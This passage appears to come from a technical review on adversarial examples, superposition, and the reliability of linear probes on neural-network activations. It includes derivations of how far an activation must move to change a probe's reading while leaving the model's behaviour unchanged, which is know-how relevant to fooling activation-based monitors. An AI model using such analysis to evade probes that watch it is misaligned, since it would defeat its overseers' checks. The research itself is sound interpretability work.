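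Ilyas and colleagues analysed this kind of problem in general and traced the vulnerability to a mismatch between the distances that matter for the data and the ordinary distance that limits changes to the input. For a fixed total variance, the vulnerability is smallest when the data vary equally in all directions.

The main experiment in "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" tested whether the features altered in adversarial examples really predict the class. The researchers altered each training image slightly so that a standard network assigned it to another class, then relabelled it as that class. An altered dog might still look like a dog to a person but carry the label "cat". The researchers then trained a new network on these images and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones.

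In one version, they chose the new label at random, so that the visible content of the image was almost useless for predicting it. In the other, they gave every image of a class the same wrong label. A network that learned from the visible content would then be wrong on ordinary images. They used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and a restricted version of ImageNet, a larger collection:

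| Training images | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy on ordinary restricted ImageNet images |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, fixed wrong label for each class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10 per cent on CIFAR-10, so the small alterations must have contained information that also predicts the class of ordinary images. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) showed that some of the success with random labels came from faint traces of robust features in the alterations. These traces could account for an accuracy of at least 23.5 per cent, out of 88 per cent. They cannot explain the results with fixed wrong labels, because there the robust features are associated with the wrong class.

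The explanation also accounts for transfer, the tendency of an adversarial example made for one network to fool others, because networks trained on similar data are likely to learn similar non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues found that the types of network that learned best from the relabelled images were also fooled most often by adversarial examples made for the original network.

In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) replied that some adversarial examples have nothing to do with predictive features. He constructed alterations that fooled one network 98.6 per cent of the time but a newly trained network only 0.8 per cent of the time. Standard adversarial examples fooled the new network 52.1 per cent of the time. He then repeated the relabelling experiment with fixed wrong labels. A network trained on standard alterations reached 23.7 per cent accuracy on ordinary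 images, while one trained on his reached 2.5 per cent. This last network had learned to associate the visible content with the wrong labels, as expected if his alterations contained nothing useful.

Nakkiran also gave an example in which the data have no vulnerable direction. The images are almost entirely black or almost entirely white, and 10 per cent of the training labels are wrong. A simple linear rule can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. A network trained until it had memorised the wrong labels changed its answer on almost every test image after changes of 0.01 per pixel. A network stopped after a single pass through the data was robust.

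The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accept that adversarial examples can come from bugs such as overfitting, and say they never meant to deny it. They claim that fixing such bugs would not eliminate adversarial examples, because some non-robust features do predict the class. The experiments support both claims. Researchers are still studying other causes, including superposition, which *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes.

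One of Nakkiran's objections is that the definition used by Ilyas and colleagues is too broad, because every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart that agrees with it on all ordinary data. Probes can have the same problem. In the three-coordinate example, the data used to fit the probe on h1 could not distinguish h1 from h1 + h2.

### From one function to two

An ordinary adversarial example changes a classifier's answer without changing the input's true class. Similarly, a change to a model's activation might alter a probe's reading but leave the model's behaviour the same. Whether this can happen depends on two functions of the same activation, the probe and the map from activation to behaviour.

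| | Ordinary adversarial example | Probe and behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | The classifier's answer | The probe's reading |
| What stays fixed | The true class of the input | What the model does |
| How we know it stayed fixed | The change is too small to alter what a person sees | Running the remaining layers gives the same behaviour |
| Must the change be small? | Yes | No |

An activation can be changed much more than an image can, because the resulting behaviour can be checked directly, whereas a large change to an image puts its true class in doubt. In this respect, a probe can more easily disagree with the behaviour map than a classifier can with the true class.

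The three explanations show how a small change can move a probe's reading, but they don't show that the model's behaviour stays the same. If the model relies on the same non-robust direction as the probe, reversing that direction may change both the reading and the behaviour. The reading would then be fragile, but it would still follow the behaviour. This is a real possibility because adversarial examples transfer between networks, which suggests that separately trained classifiers often learn the same fragile features.

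In the two-coordinate example, suppose a probe computes h1 + 40·h2. Lowering h2 by 0.25 changes the probe's reading from 5 to −5. Lowering h2 also changes the model's behaviour if that behaviour depends on h1 + 40·h2, but not if it depends only on h1. The probe is equally fragile in both cases, but different readings accompany the same behaviour only in the second.

### The angle between the probe and the behaviour

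For small moves, the angle θ between the probe's direction w and the behaviour's gradient g determines how far an activation must move to change the probe's reading without changing the behaviour. Here, the behaviour is a single number, such as the margin between "yes" and "no", and both w and g are scaled to length 1. If θ is more than 90°, we can reverse w, so we take θ to lie between 0° and 90°.

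A move δ leaves the behaviour unchanged to first order if g · δ = 0. It shifts the probe's score by w · δ. Any probe direction can be split into a part along g and a part perpendicular to it:

w = cos θ · g + sin θ · u

where u has length 1 and is perpendicular to g. Since g · δ = 0, the part along g contributes nothing, and the score shifts by sin θ · (u · δ). The product u · δ can't exceed the length of δ. To shift the score by m, the move must therefore have a length of at least

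m / sin θ

and the shortest such move goes straight along u.

| Angle θ | Cosine of the angle | Shortest move that shifts the score by m |
|---|---|---|
| 90° | 0 | m |
| 30° | 0.87 | 2m |
| 5° | 0.996 | about 11.5m |
| 0° | 1 | impossible |

The earlier three-coordinate example fits this formula. The probe direction is (1, 0, 0) and the output h1 + h2 has its gradient along (1, 1, 0), so the angle between them is 45°. Moving from (2, 0, 0) to (0, 2, 0) lowers the probe's reading by 2 without changing the output. The length of this move is 2√2 (about 2.83), which equals 2/sin 45°.

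Without any condition on the behaviour, shifting the score by m takes a move of length m along w. Keeping the behaviour fixed multiplies that length by 1/sin θ, which stays small until w and the gradient are almost parallel. A cosine of 0.87 would usually count as very close agreement in a space with thousands of dimensions, yet it only doubles the length. A tenfold increase requires a cosine of about 0.995. A random direction in 4,096 dimensions is almost perpendicular to the gradient, so the increase is negligible.

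The shift m matters as much as the angle. In the two-coordinate example, the class averages are 2.01 apart, but only 0.25 apart along the direction of the probe h1 + 40·h2. If the behaviour depends on h1 alone, the angle is about 88.6°, so a move of about 0.25 can take the reading from one class average to the other without changing the behaviour. The move is short because the classes lie close together along the probe's direction, which makes the direction non-robust, and because that direction has almost nothing to do with the behaviour, which makes the probe misaligned with the model.

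A probe can work correctly even when its direction is misaligned with the gradient of a behaviour. For example, a probe for the language of a text should give the same reading whether the model is about to answer "yes" or "no", so its direction may be perpendicular to the gradient of the yes/no margin. Misalignment becomes a problem when someone uses the probe's reading as a substitute for measuring the behaviour.

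Ilyas and colleagues proved that, in their model of two overlapping classes, training against worst-case changes can reduce the largest possible angle between a classifier's gradient and the line joining the class averages. But this angle measures how closely a classifier follows its data, and a probe could follow the data perfectly while pointing away from the direction the model uses.

If several outputs must stay fixed, θ becomes the angle between w and the whole subspace spanned by their gradients. With 100 independent outputs in 4,096 dimensions, a typical random probe direction lies almost entirely outside that subspace, and the shortest move is only about 1 per cent longer than m. With 4,000 outputs, it is about 6.5m. If the gradients span the whole space, as they may when all the token probabilities must stay exactly the same, no move satisfies the condition, whatever the probe direction.

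### Where the linear condition fails

The derivation treats the behaviour map as flat, and the error from ignoring curvature typically grows with the square of the move's length. At 5°, the move is about 11.5 times as long as at 90°, so the error can be about 130 times as large. The formula is therefore least reliable for the best-aligned probes.

Curvature can also let a probe's reading change while the output stays the same, even when the probe direction matches the gradient at the starting activation. The linear condition rules this out when the output is linear. Take the earlier output h1 + h3² and a probe that reads h1. At (0, 0, 0), the probe direction and the gradient are identical, so θ is 0°. Moving to (−1, 0, 1) lowers the reading by 1 but leaves the output at 0. The gradient also varies between prompts, so a fixed probe has a different angle on each one.

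A looser definition of behaviour weakens the condition too. In the earlier example, the model prints "yes" whenever h1 + h2 is at least 1 but below 3. A probe that reads h1 + h2 is perfectly aligned, but its reading can fall from 2 to 1 while the model still prints "yes". If only the printed word has to stay the same, the move doesn't have to be perpendicular to the gradient and can be shorter than m/sin θ.

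The formula also doesn't account for which activations a prompt can produce. The shortest move usually leads to a point that only an intervention can reach, so someone who can only write prompts may have to move the activations much further. As long as the linear approximation holds, m/sin θ is still a lower bound on the distance a prompt must move them, but the actual distance may be much larger.

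### How much of the output an activation can control

In *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations and Tokens*, Fort (2025) measured the converse effect, namely how much a model's output can change when someone can choose some of its activations. He tested models with 33 million to 2.8 billion parameters and changed the activations between the embedding layer and the first transformer layer. The aim was to make the model write a sequence of randomly chosen tokens that it would not normally write.

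The length of text that could be controlled grew in proportion to the number of dimensions changed. Fort writes the relation as

t_max = κ · f · a

where a is the number of token positions whose activations change, f is the fraction of coordinates changed at each position, and t_max is the length at which half the attempts succeed. The constant κ differs between models and gives the number of output tokens that one complete activation can determine.

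| Model | Dimensions per activation | Output tokens controlled (κ) | Dimensions needed per output token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 512 | 24.2 | 21.2 |
| Pythia-410M | 1,024 | 70.1 | 14.6 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 128.4 | 16.0 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2,560 | 104.9 | 24.4 |
| Phi-1 | 2,048 | 42.8 | 47.9 |
| Phi-1.5 | 2,048 | 78.4 | 26.1 |

In Pythia-70M, changing a quarter of one activation's coordinates would control about six tokens. Fort also gives κ as 119 for Pythia-1.4B, slightly below the value in the table.

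He argues that κ is proportional to the number of dimensions in an activation, which is what we would expect if vulnerability came from the input space being much larger than the output space. The proportionality is rough. Three of the models have 2,048-dimensional activations, but their values of κ range from 43 to 128, so training or other differences between the models must matter too. The relation also depends on how many coordinates change, not how far they move, so it can't be combined directly with m/sin θ.

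The results fit the idea that an activation can vary a great deal and still produce the same short output. If about 21 of 512 dimensions are enough to determine one token, many different choices of coordinates should be able to produce it. A fixed sequence of 24 tokens would take up nearly all 512 dimensions, leaving the activation little room to vary. This is an inference from success rates, however, and a failed search doesn't prove that no suitable activation exists.

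Fort's comparison with ordinary text gives some idea of how much the restriction to real prompts matters. In Pythia-70M, it took about eight replaced input tokens to control one output token, whereas one freely chosen activation controlled about 24. A freely chosen activation was therefore about 200 times as powerful per position as a replaced token. Fort attributes most of the difference to the number of options. An input token is one of about 50,000, while an activation in this model consists of 512 numbers that can each take many values.

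## Superposition: more features than dimensions

Ilyas and colleagues traced non-robust directions to patterns in the training data. Such directions may also come from how a network stores what it has learned. A 4,096-dimensional activation space can contain at most 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model probably represents many more features than that. Under superposition, the network represents the extra features with directions that overlap with the others.

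### Why sparse features can share dimensions

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that very small networks use superposition when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs. In the paper's experiments, an input is a list of feature values, each of which is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network multiplies this list by a matrix W to produce a shorter activation. It then estimates the original list by multiplying the activation by the transpose of W, adding a constant for each feature (the bias) and applying a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

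One network had to fit five features of varying importance into two dimensions. When the features were dense, it gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When 80 per cent of the values were zero, it stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

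Two features can share one dimension with little error if they are sparse, meaning that each is rarely active. If one feature pushes the activation up and the other pushes it down, the activation is x1 − x2. When only the first is active, at 0.7, the activation is 0.7, and a ReLU readout correctly gives 0.7 for the first feature and 0 for the second. When both are active at 0.7, the activation is 0 and the readout wrongly gives 0 for both. But if each feature is independently active in 1 per cent of inputs, both are active in only 1 input in 10,000.

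The ReLU is essential to superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, notes that as the two features become sparser, a ReLU readout recovers both almost perfectly, while every linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. Elhage and colleagues found that a network without a ReLU never used superposition, however sparse the features were.

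The number of almost perpendicular directions in a space grows exponentially with its number of dimensions. A network can therefore store many more features than it has dimensions if it can tolerate a small overlap between each pair of features.

### Reading one feature picks up the others

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, give a formula for the effect of these overlaps. Suppose the activation h is a sum of feature directions v_i, each of length 1 and multiplied by the feature's strength a_i. Reading feature j along its own direction gives

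v_j · h = a_j + Σ a_i (v_j · v_i), summed over every other feature i

The first term is the correct value, and the rest is interference. Every other active feature adds its strength times its overlap with feature j. If the directions are perpendicular, the overlaps are zero and the reading is exact.

In the pentagon, five features lie at 72° intervals in a plane, so neighbours overlap by cos 72° = 0.309 and the others by cos 144° = −0.809. Take feature 0 and its two neighbours, features 1 and 4. The sum of the neighbours' vectors points along feature 0's own direction and has length 2 × 0.309 = 0.618. Multiplying this sum by 1.618 gives feature 0's vector exactly, so the same activation has two descriptions:

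| | Feature 0 | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strengths if feature 0 alone is active | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Strengths if only its neighbours are active | 0 | 1.618 | 0 | 0 | 1.618 |
| Reading in both cases | 1 | 0.309 | −0.809 | −0.809 | 0.309 |

The toy data limit strengths to 1, but the problem still arises within that range: feature 0 at 0.6 gives the same activation as its two neighbours both at 0.97. With 90 per cent of values at zero, a given feature is the only one active in 6.6 per cent of inputs, while a given pair are the only two active in 0.7 per cent. Assuming that a single feature produced the activation is therefore usually, but not always, correct.

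A limit on the number of active features can remove the ambiguity. If two different lists of at most K features gave the same activation, subtracting one from the other would leave a combination of at most 2K directions that adds up to zero. This is impossible if every set of 2K directions is linearly independent. In a plane, any two of the pentagon's directions are independent but any three are not, so the description is unique only when K is 1. In 4,096 dimensions, K can in principle be as high as 2,048, although even slight noise can make different descriptions indistinguishable at much smaller values of K.

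*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) extends this reasoning to cases where the set of available features can also vary. It compares this set to an ordinary dictionary. If a dictionary with one word fewer still describes every situation perfectly, it must use twice as many words for some situation. The pentagon is an example, because describing its activation without feature 0 takes two features instead of one.

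### When small overlaps add up

High-dimensional spaces make each overlap small, but more features can be active at once, and their contributions can add up. Suppose feature j is absent and 64 other features are active at strength 1 in a 4,096-dimensional activation. Each overlaps with v_j by +1/64 or −1/64, a typical size for random directions in that space, and adds that amount to the reading. If the signs are random, the contributions mostly cancel, typically leaving a total of about √64/64 = 0.125 in size. If all the signs are positive, they add up to 1.0, the same reading that feature j would give if it were active alone at strength 1.

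All 64 signs will almost never agree by chance, but an error doesn't require that. If a probe counts a feature as present when its reading is at least 0.5, only 48 or more of the signs have to be positive. With random signs, this happens about 4 times in 100,000. If the overlaps behaved like independent coin flips, about four absent features would reach the threshold on a typical input in a model with 100,000 features.

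Training makes the signs of the interference between features less random. Elhage and colleagues found that their networks tended to place features that often occur together in perpendicular directions, and features that rarely occur together in opposite ones. Ordinary inputs may therefore cause less interference than we would expect from random signs, while unusual combinations of features may cause more.

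Interference also explains why linear readouts need many dimensions. When the interference from k active features adds up in the same direction, it contributes about k/√d to the reading in d dimensions, so d must grow with k² to keep the interference below a fixed limit. Shi and colleagues report a nearly quadratic requirement for any single linear map that must recover every combination of active features. An algorithm that searches for a sparse explanation of the whole activation can succeed with a number of dimensions roughly proportional to k, apart from a logarithmic factor.

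This interference depends mainly on how many features are active at once, so the total number stored can be very large. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes between linear representation, where an activation is a sum of feature directions, and linear accessibility, where a linear readout can recover each feature from that sum. It concludes that, at reasonable levels of sparsity, a layer can store exponentially many features in a form that later layers can easily read.

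### What overlaps mean for behaviour

Superposition can make different sets of features produce the same activation, as in the pentagon, and different activations produce the same reading, as in the 4,096-dimensional example.

The pentagon's ambiguity involves only one activation, so it doesn't explain why many activations produce the same behaviour. The later layers receive the same two numbers whichever description is correct, so they compute the same output. The ambiguity is a problem for anyone trying to work out which features those numbers represent.

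An activation with only feature j active gives a reading of 1.0 for that feature. So does an activation with 64 other features active whose overlaps with feature j add up to 1.0, even though the two activations are about eight units apart. If the rest of the network used only this reading, both activations would produce the same behaviour.

Fixing one linear reading in 4,096 dimensions leaves 4,095 dimensions free whether or not the features overlap, so superposition is not the source of this freedom. Overlap does change what the reading means. If the features are perpendicular, all activations with the same reading for feature j contain feature j at the same strength, but if the features overlap, some of those activations may not contain it at all.

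Superposition can reduce the number of directions in which an activation can change without affecting behaviour. In the pentagon, any two of the five readings fix both coordinates of the activation, so if a network's behaviour depended on all five, the activation could not change without changing the behaviour. The same can be true of a language model's scores for its whole vocabulary, for the reason given in the null-space argument. The more features a behaviour depends on, the less superposition helps to explain why different activations produce it.

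As with non-robust directions, the model doesn't necessarily make the same errors as the probe. With superposition, this depends on whether later layers suppress the interference, which a ReLU with a negative bias can do.

A fitted probe can tilt away from v_j to reduce interference from features that often appear in its training examples. But in 4,096 dimensions it can be perpendicular to at most 4,095 independent directions, so it cannot avoid all the interference from 100,000 features.

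### Adversarial changes that follow the overlaps

If interference can produce a false reading, someone could cause one deliberately by slightly changing many features that overlap with the target. Elhage and colleagues tested this by changing their toy networks' inputs by up to 10 per cent of the average input's length. The networks' vulnerability to these changes more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely tracked the number of features stored per dimension. Elhage and colleagues were hesitant to say how far superposition explains adversarial examples in practice.

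Stevinson and colleagues studied the connection using a synthetic problem, the argmax task. Each input contains several numbers as evidence for each of k classes, and the correct answer is the class whose numbers have the largest total. Each network multiplies the input by an encoder matrix W_e to compress it into m dimensions, where m is less than k. It then scores each class c by taking the dot product of the resulting activation and a class vector w_c. The networks were more than 95 per cent accurate. Because the totals determine the correct answer, the researchers could check that a change to the input had fooled the network without changing the true class.

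Their Proposition 1 gives the most efficient way to raise the score of a target class t relative to the original class s. A small input change δ moves the activation by W_eδ, so it changes the difference between the two scores by (w_t − w_s) · W_eδ. For a fixed length of δ, this is largest when

δ is proportional to W_eᵀ(w_t − w_s)

In these networks, the encoder's direction for each class roughly matches that class's vector. The change to the evidence for any class c is therefore roughly proportional to w_c · (w_t − w_s). If the class vectors are perpendicular, this change is zero for every class except s and t. If they overlap, the most efficient change also alters the evidence for other classes.

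The pentagon shows how large this effect can be. Suppose its five vectors represent classes, and the aim is to make the network choose class 1 instead of class 0:

| Class | 0 (original) | 1 (target) | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative change in its evidence | −0.69 | +0.69 | +1.12 | 0 | −1.12 |

The largest changes are to classes 2 and 4, although neither is the original class or the target. Someone who didn't know how the network arranged its classes would find the pattern arbitrary.

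Stevinson and colleagues compared the formula's predictions with changes found by projected gradient descent, a search that repeatedly follows the gradient. The average cosine similarity was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in 10 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. Random directions had a similarity of about zero. A gradient search on a linear network should find nearly the same direction as the formula, so the close match mostly confirms the algebra.

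Their control experiments are better evidence that superposition is responsible. When the number of dimensions equalled the number of classes, the network learned perpendicular class vectors, and none of 1,000 attempts produced a successful adversarial example at any size of change they tested. As they added classes without adding dimensions, accuracy under attack fell steadily. When they forced one class vector to stay perpendicular to the rest, attacks between the other classes did not change the evidence for that class.

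The overlaps also affected whether an attack on one network fooled another. With independent inputs, networks trained from different random starting points arranged their classes differently, and 5 per cent of attacks transferred. When the researchers paired the classes so that evidence for both tended to appear together, 33 per cent transferred. When correlations linked all the classes in a ring, the networks learned nearly identical arrangements and 98 per cent transferred. Rotating an arrangement makes no difference, because it leaves every overlap unchanged.

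### Tests on image classifiers

Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers, which process patches of an image much as language models process tokens, on four sets of photographs. They added a narrow layer before the final classification and varied its width. For each successful attack, they compared two lists of numbers covering every class except the original and the target. One listed how much the change to the image pushed towards each class. The other gave the value predicted from the overlaps between class vectors. The table shows the average correlation between the lists:

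| Dimensions per class | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.16 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| STL-10 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.18 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.33 |

Stronger weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, also raised the correlation in the CIFAR-10 network, from 0.14 to 0.79, without an added narrow layer. It reduced the number of dimensions the network effectively used from 29 to 6.

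These correlations measure how well the overlaps predict the pattern of an attack, not how vulnerable the overlaps make the network. To first order, they measure how closely the attack moves the activation along the line from the original class vector to the target's. With ten classes in two dimensions, a successful attack can move the activation in few other directions, so part of the increase in narrow layers would be expected anyway. The narrowest layer also reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 89.3 to 58.7 per cent, although replications with another type of network kept higher accuracy and showed the same trend in the overlaps.

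Attacks still succeeded when there was one dimension per class, and in that setting the overlaps predicted the pattern of attacks poorly on CIFAR-10 and STL-10. This fits the researchers' conclusion that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for adversarial vulnerability. They say it may be the main cause when a network has little capacity and a secondary cause in other cases.

### Does robustness reduce superposition?

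*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* tests whether superposition and robustness affect each other. Its toy networks compressed 100 features into 20 dimensions. To vary superposition, the researchers trained 30 networks on data in which each feature appeared in 10 to 100 per cent of inputs. Sparser features led to more superposition and greater vulnerability to attack. With attacks designed like those of Elhage and colleagues, vulnerability correlated with the number of features per dimension at about 0.99.

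The relationship was less regular under a gradient-based attack. Vulnerability dropped when the network arranged its features in opposite pairs, even though it was storing more features than dimensions. Vulnerability therefore depends on how the features overlap as well as how many there are.

To test the other direction, the researchers trained new toy networks on an equal mix of ordinary and adversarial inputs. These networks were more robust and stored fewer features per dimension. In the networks they compared in detail, the average overlap was about twice as high in the ordinary network as in the robust one. Some robust networks were less vulnerable than expected from their amount of superposition, which again suggests that the arrangement matters.

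In a real network, ResNet18 trained on ImageNet photographs, the researchers had no way to change superposition directly, so they could test only whether greater robustness reduces it. Because they also couldn't count the network's true features, they measured superposition indirectly by training sparse autoencoders to rebuild activations from 8, 16 or 32 directions at a time. Networks trained to withstand larger attacks had smaller reconstruction errors, as expected if robust training reduces superposition. The researchers could think of no other explanation, but simpler activations might be easier to rebuild for reasons unrelated to superposition.

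In tests on 100,000 images, an ordinary image activated an average of 126 directions in these autoencoders in the last part of the network, while an image altered by projected gradient descent activated 351, or 2.8 times as many. An image altered by a simpler attack, which uses a single gradient step, activated 128. Interference could explain the large increase under the stronger attack, but the count alone doesn't show that interference caused the misclassification.

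Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that training for robustness doesn't always reduce superposition. They used sparse autoencoders to measure how evenly the total activation was spread across the learned directions. Four directions with equal shares count as four effective features, but if one has 97 per cent and the others have 1 per cent each, the four together count as about 1.2. They measured superposition as the number of effective features divided by the number of neurons.

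By this measure, adversarial training sometimes increased superposition while making the network more robust. This happened when the task was simple and the network had capacity to spare. When the task was harder or the network smaller, adversarial training reduced the number of effective features. The pattern held across three image datasets and several types of network, including ResNet-18.

Bereska and colleagues conclude that their findings contradict the simple hypothesis that superposition causes vulnerability. If their measure is sound, the findings do rule out the claim that robust networks always have less superposition. But a count of effective features doesn't show how the features overlap. A network could use more features and still be more robust if they were arranged so that interference rarely added up, which would be consistent with the toy results for opposite pairs.

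### From image classifiers to language-model activations

The readout formula transfers to language models more directly than the rest of this research, because it holds for any activation that is a sum of overlapping feature directions, whether the input was an image or a sentence. The assumption that a language model's activations have this form is less secure. Researchers usually apply probes to intermediate layers, but Stevinson and colleagues worked with class vectors that they could read from the final layer. They note that extending their analysis to intermediate layers would first require finding the features there.

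Indirect evidence suggests that superposition is common in language models. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) argues that earlier theories of why larger models perform better assumed only weak superposition and may not describe large language models well. In its toy models with strong superposition, error fell roughly in inverse proportion to the number of dimensions.

*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) examines interference in the connections between features. When two layers both store features in superposition, some of the calculated connections between their features result only from overlap. In toy networks trained from different random starting points, the useful connections agreed, but the accidental ones were largely independent. Earlier work on a one-layer language model had found a similar pattern in the connections from the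 model's features to its output scores. Olah and colleagues call their note very preliminary and ask readers to have low confidence in its claims. If this interpretation is right, interference affects a language model's own computation as well as probe readings.

In the image experiments, an attacker can slightly alter every pixel to activate many features in whatever combination is needed. A prompt is made of whole tokens, so there may be no choice of tokens that activates 64 unrelated features with matching signs.

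Like the earlier research on adversarial examples, these studies looked for changes that made the output wrong. They suggest that overlapping features could make a probe on a language model unreliable, but they do not test whether the model's behaviour would stay the same when the probe's reading changed.

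## Probes that read what the model does not use

Researchers train a probe to predict a label from an activation, regardless of how later layers use that activation. The probe can therefore put weight on directions that help predict the label but barely affect the model's output. If two activations differ mainly along these directions, the probe can give different readings even though the model behaves the same way. Some of the apparent variety in activation patterns may therefore come from the choice of probe.

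This argument depends on the difference between decodability and use. A probe may recover a property from the activations even though changing how they represent it would not change the model's behaviour.

### Early critiques of probing

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked whether a probe's accuracy comes from the activations or from the probe's ability to learn the task. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For comparison, they built a control task in which each word in the vocabulary has a random tag that stays the same wherever the word appears. Because the tags are arbitrary, a probe can learn them only by memorising which word has which tag. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

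| Probe | Part-of-speech accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the large neural network could have got its score mostly by memorising words. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objected that the control task is too unlike real language. For example, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but its control tag never changes.

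Selectivity is still a standard check, and Barez and colleagues include it in their 2026 review. It helps show that a property is decodable, but it doesn't test whether the model uses that property.

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT, a model trained to predict words from their context, uses a given property by removing it from the activations and measuring how much worse the predictions became. They fitted a linear classifier to predict the property from the activations, removed the directions the classifier relied on, and fitted another classifier to what was left. They repeated this until a new classifier did little better than always guessing the most common label. They then had BERT predict words from the altered activations, and compared the results with those from removing the same number of random directions.

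| Property | Probe accuracy | Accuracy of guessing the most common label | Word prediction after removing the property | Word prediction after removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 13.2% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 31.8% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
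| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Elazar and colleagues removed information that probes could find in BERT and measured the effect on BERT's accuracy, which was about 94 per cent before any removal. A probe could find the boundaries of phrases, but removing that information did not harm BERT's accuracy. Across the properties they studied, they found no correlation between how accurately a probe could find a property and how much removing it reduced BERT's accuracy.

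In this test, BERT's input included the word it had to predict. When the researchers hid the word, removing phrase boundaries lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points from 57.7 per cent. The model may therefore use a property in one setting but not in another.

How a probe is fitted matters too. In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Marks and Tegmark compared probes that classify statements as true or false. A probe whose direction ran from the average activation for false statements to the average for true ones was about as accurate as one fitted by logistic regression, but shifting activations along its direction changed the model's output more.

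### How quiet directions get large weights

A probe can give a large weight to a direction that carries no information about the label. Haufe and colleagues made this point about brain recordings in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2014). A later brain-imaging paper, *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome*, illustrates it with two measurements. One equals the target minus some noise, and the other is the noise alone. Their sum equals the target, so both get a weight of 1, although the second is unrelated to the target.

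In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) describe another way that unhelpful directions can get large weights. They consider probes that predict a number, such as a year of birth, and first shift the activations and the target so that each averages zero. They then describe each activation by its coordinates along the principal directions of the activations, which are perpendicular and chosen so that the coordinates are uncorrelated.

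An ordinary least-squares probe minimises the sum of squared errors. A ridge probe also pays a penalty of λ times the sum of its squared weights, which is a form of regularisation. Since the coordinates are uncorrelated, we can find the best weight for each principal direction separately. If example j has the coordinate z_j and the target f_j, the weight w minimises

Σ (w·z_j − f_j)² + λw²

Setting the derivative to zero gives w(Σz_j² + λ) = Σz_j·f_j. Dividing by the number of examples, n, gives

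w = cov / (σ² + λ/n)

where cov is the covariance between the coordinate and the target, and σ² is the variance of the coordinate.

In a finite sample of size n, even a direction unrelated to the target has a small covariance with it by chance. This covariance is typically about σ·σ_f/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of the activations along the direction and σ_f is that of the target. Without a penalty, we divide this by σ² and get a weight of about σ_f/(σ√n), so the less the activations vary along the direction, the larger the weight is.

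For example, suppose there are 10,000 examples and the target has a standard deviation of 1:

| Direction | Standard deviation σ | Covariance with the target | Weight with λ = 0 | Weight with λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used by the model | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.495 |
| Quiet and unrelated to the target | 0.001 | 0.00001 | 10 | 0.001 |

Without a penalty, the probe's direction is about 87° from the direction the model uses. This is hard to see from the probe's readings on ordinary activations, because variation along the quiet direction typically changes them by only 10 × 0.001 = 0.01, compared with 0.5 for variation along the direction the model uses. But moving an activation by 0.1 along the quiet direction changes the reading by 1, the same as moving it by 2 along the direction the model uses. Fitting has produced a non-robust probe, even though the data contain a much more robust way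 to predict the target.

A small penalty removes almost all the weight on the quiet direction. As the penalty grows, the probe's direction approaches the direction of covariance with the target. For a label with two values, this is the direction between the two class averages. Marks and Tegmark found that this kind of probe had more effect on the output.

Ridge regression doesn't guarantee that a probe finds what the model uses. The penalty suppresses every quiet direction, including any that the model relies on. Rescaling the data can also bring the original problem back. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, points out that researchers often give every coordinate the same variance before fitting a probe. Converting the probe's weights back to the original units divides each weight by its coordinate's original standard deviation, which increases the weights on quiet coordinates.

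### Tests on two language models

Emneby and colleagues compared both kinds of probe with a direction found by distributed alignment search (DAS). DAS also looks for a direction, but it selects one by whether intervening on it changes the output as intended, not by how well it predicts the label.

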